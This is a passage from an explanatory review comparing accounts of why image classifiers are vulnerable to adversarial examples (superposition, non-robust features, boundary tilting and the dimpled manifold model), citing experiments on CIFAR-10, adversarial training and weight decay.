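Stevinson and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers are a better test. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores and checked whether the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap can't be the whole explanation. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

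Gorton and Lewis expect adversarial training to lower accuracy because reducing superposition leaves the network less room for features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this to the account by Ilyas and colleagues, proposing that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. In its experiments, adversarially trained models dropped more features than naturally trained ones, and the dropped features had interfered more with the others.

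### Which accounts compete

These accounts are all compatible with a large gradient-aligned subspace, since one nearby flat boundary is enough to produce it. The 50 nearest-boundary directions are harder to explain. A single tilted boundary provides only one such direction, and a linear network with ten classes, like those in the analysis by Stevinson and colleagues, provides at most nine. A dimple could provide more because it curves around an image. But a shallow dimple is much wider than it is deep, so later directions should be much longer than the first. In the study by Paiton and colleagues, the tenth direction was typically only about 1.5 times as long as the first. Non-robust features could supply any number of directions, but that account doesn't predict how many.

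Overfitting and predictive features are competing explanations for why the boundary is close to the images. The experiment with wrong labels is evidence against overfitting as the only explanation, because the second network learned something from the perturbations that worked on new photographs. However, Tanay and Griffin also allow for tilting that improves accuracy. If images vary little in a direction that still helps separate the classes, that direction is hard to distinguish from a predictive, non-robust feature.

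The dimpled manifold model and the feature account differ on what adversarial training changes. If training only deepens the dimples, the boundary should keep roughly the same shape and move about as far as the attack requires. The CIFAR-10 results fit this prediction, since distances to the boundary grew roughly eightfold while the way they increase from one direction to the next changed little. But the boundary also moved most in high frequencies, where the training perturbations had almost no content, which fits a change of features better. Shamir and colleagues themselves regard the two accounts as complementary, with directions off the image surface corresponding to non-robust features.

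Superposition is also compatible with non-robust features, because one account concerns how the network stores features and the other concerns what the data contain. The two accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how its direction overlaps with others. Testing this in an image network would require changing the overlap without changing the features, which researchers can't yet do.

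Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, may offer an easier test. In Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers, a similar penalty made adversarial examples weaker. Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced the effective dimension of an image network's representation from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation between overlap and attack effects from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that standard regularisation may therefore create vulnerability, but this experiment measured the pattern of the attacks, not how large they had to be. Measuring the boundary distance in the same networks would show whether weight decay moves the boundary closer or farther away.
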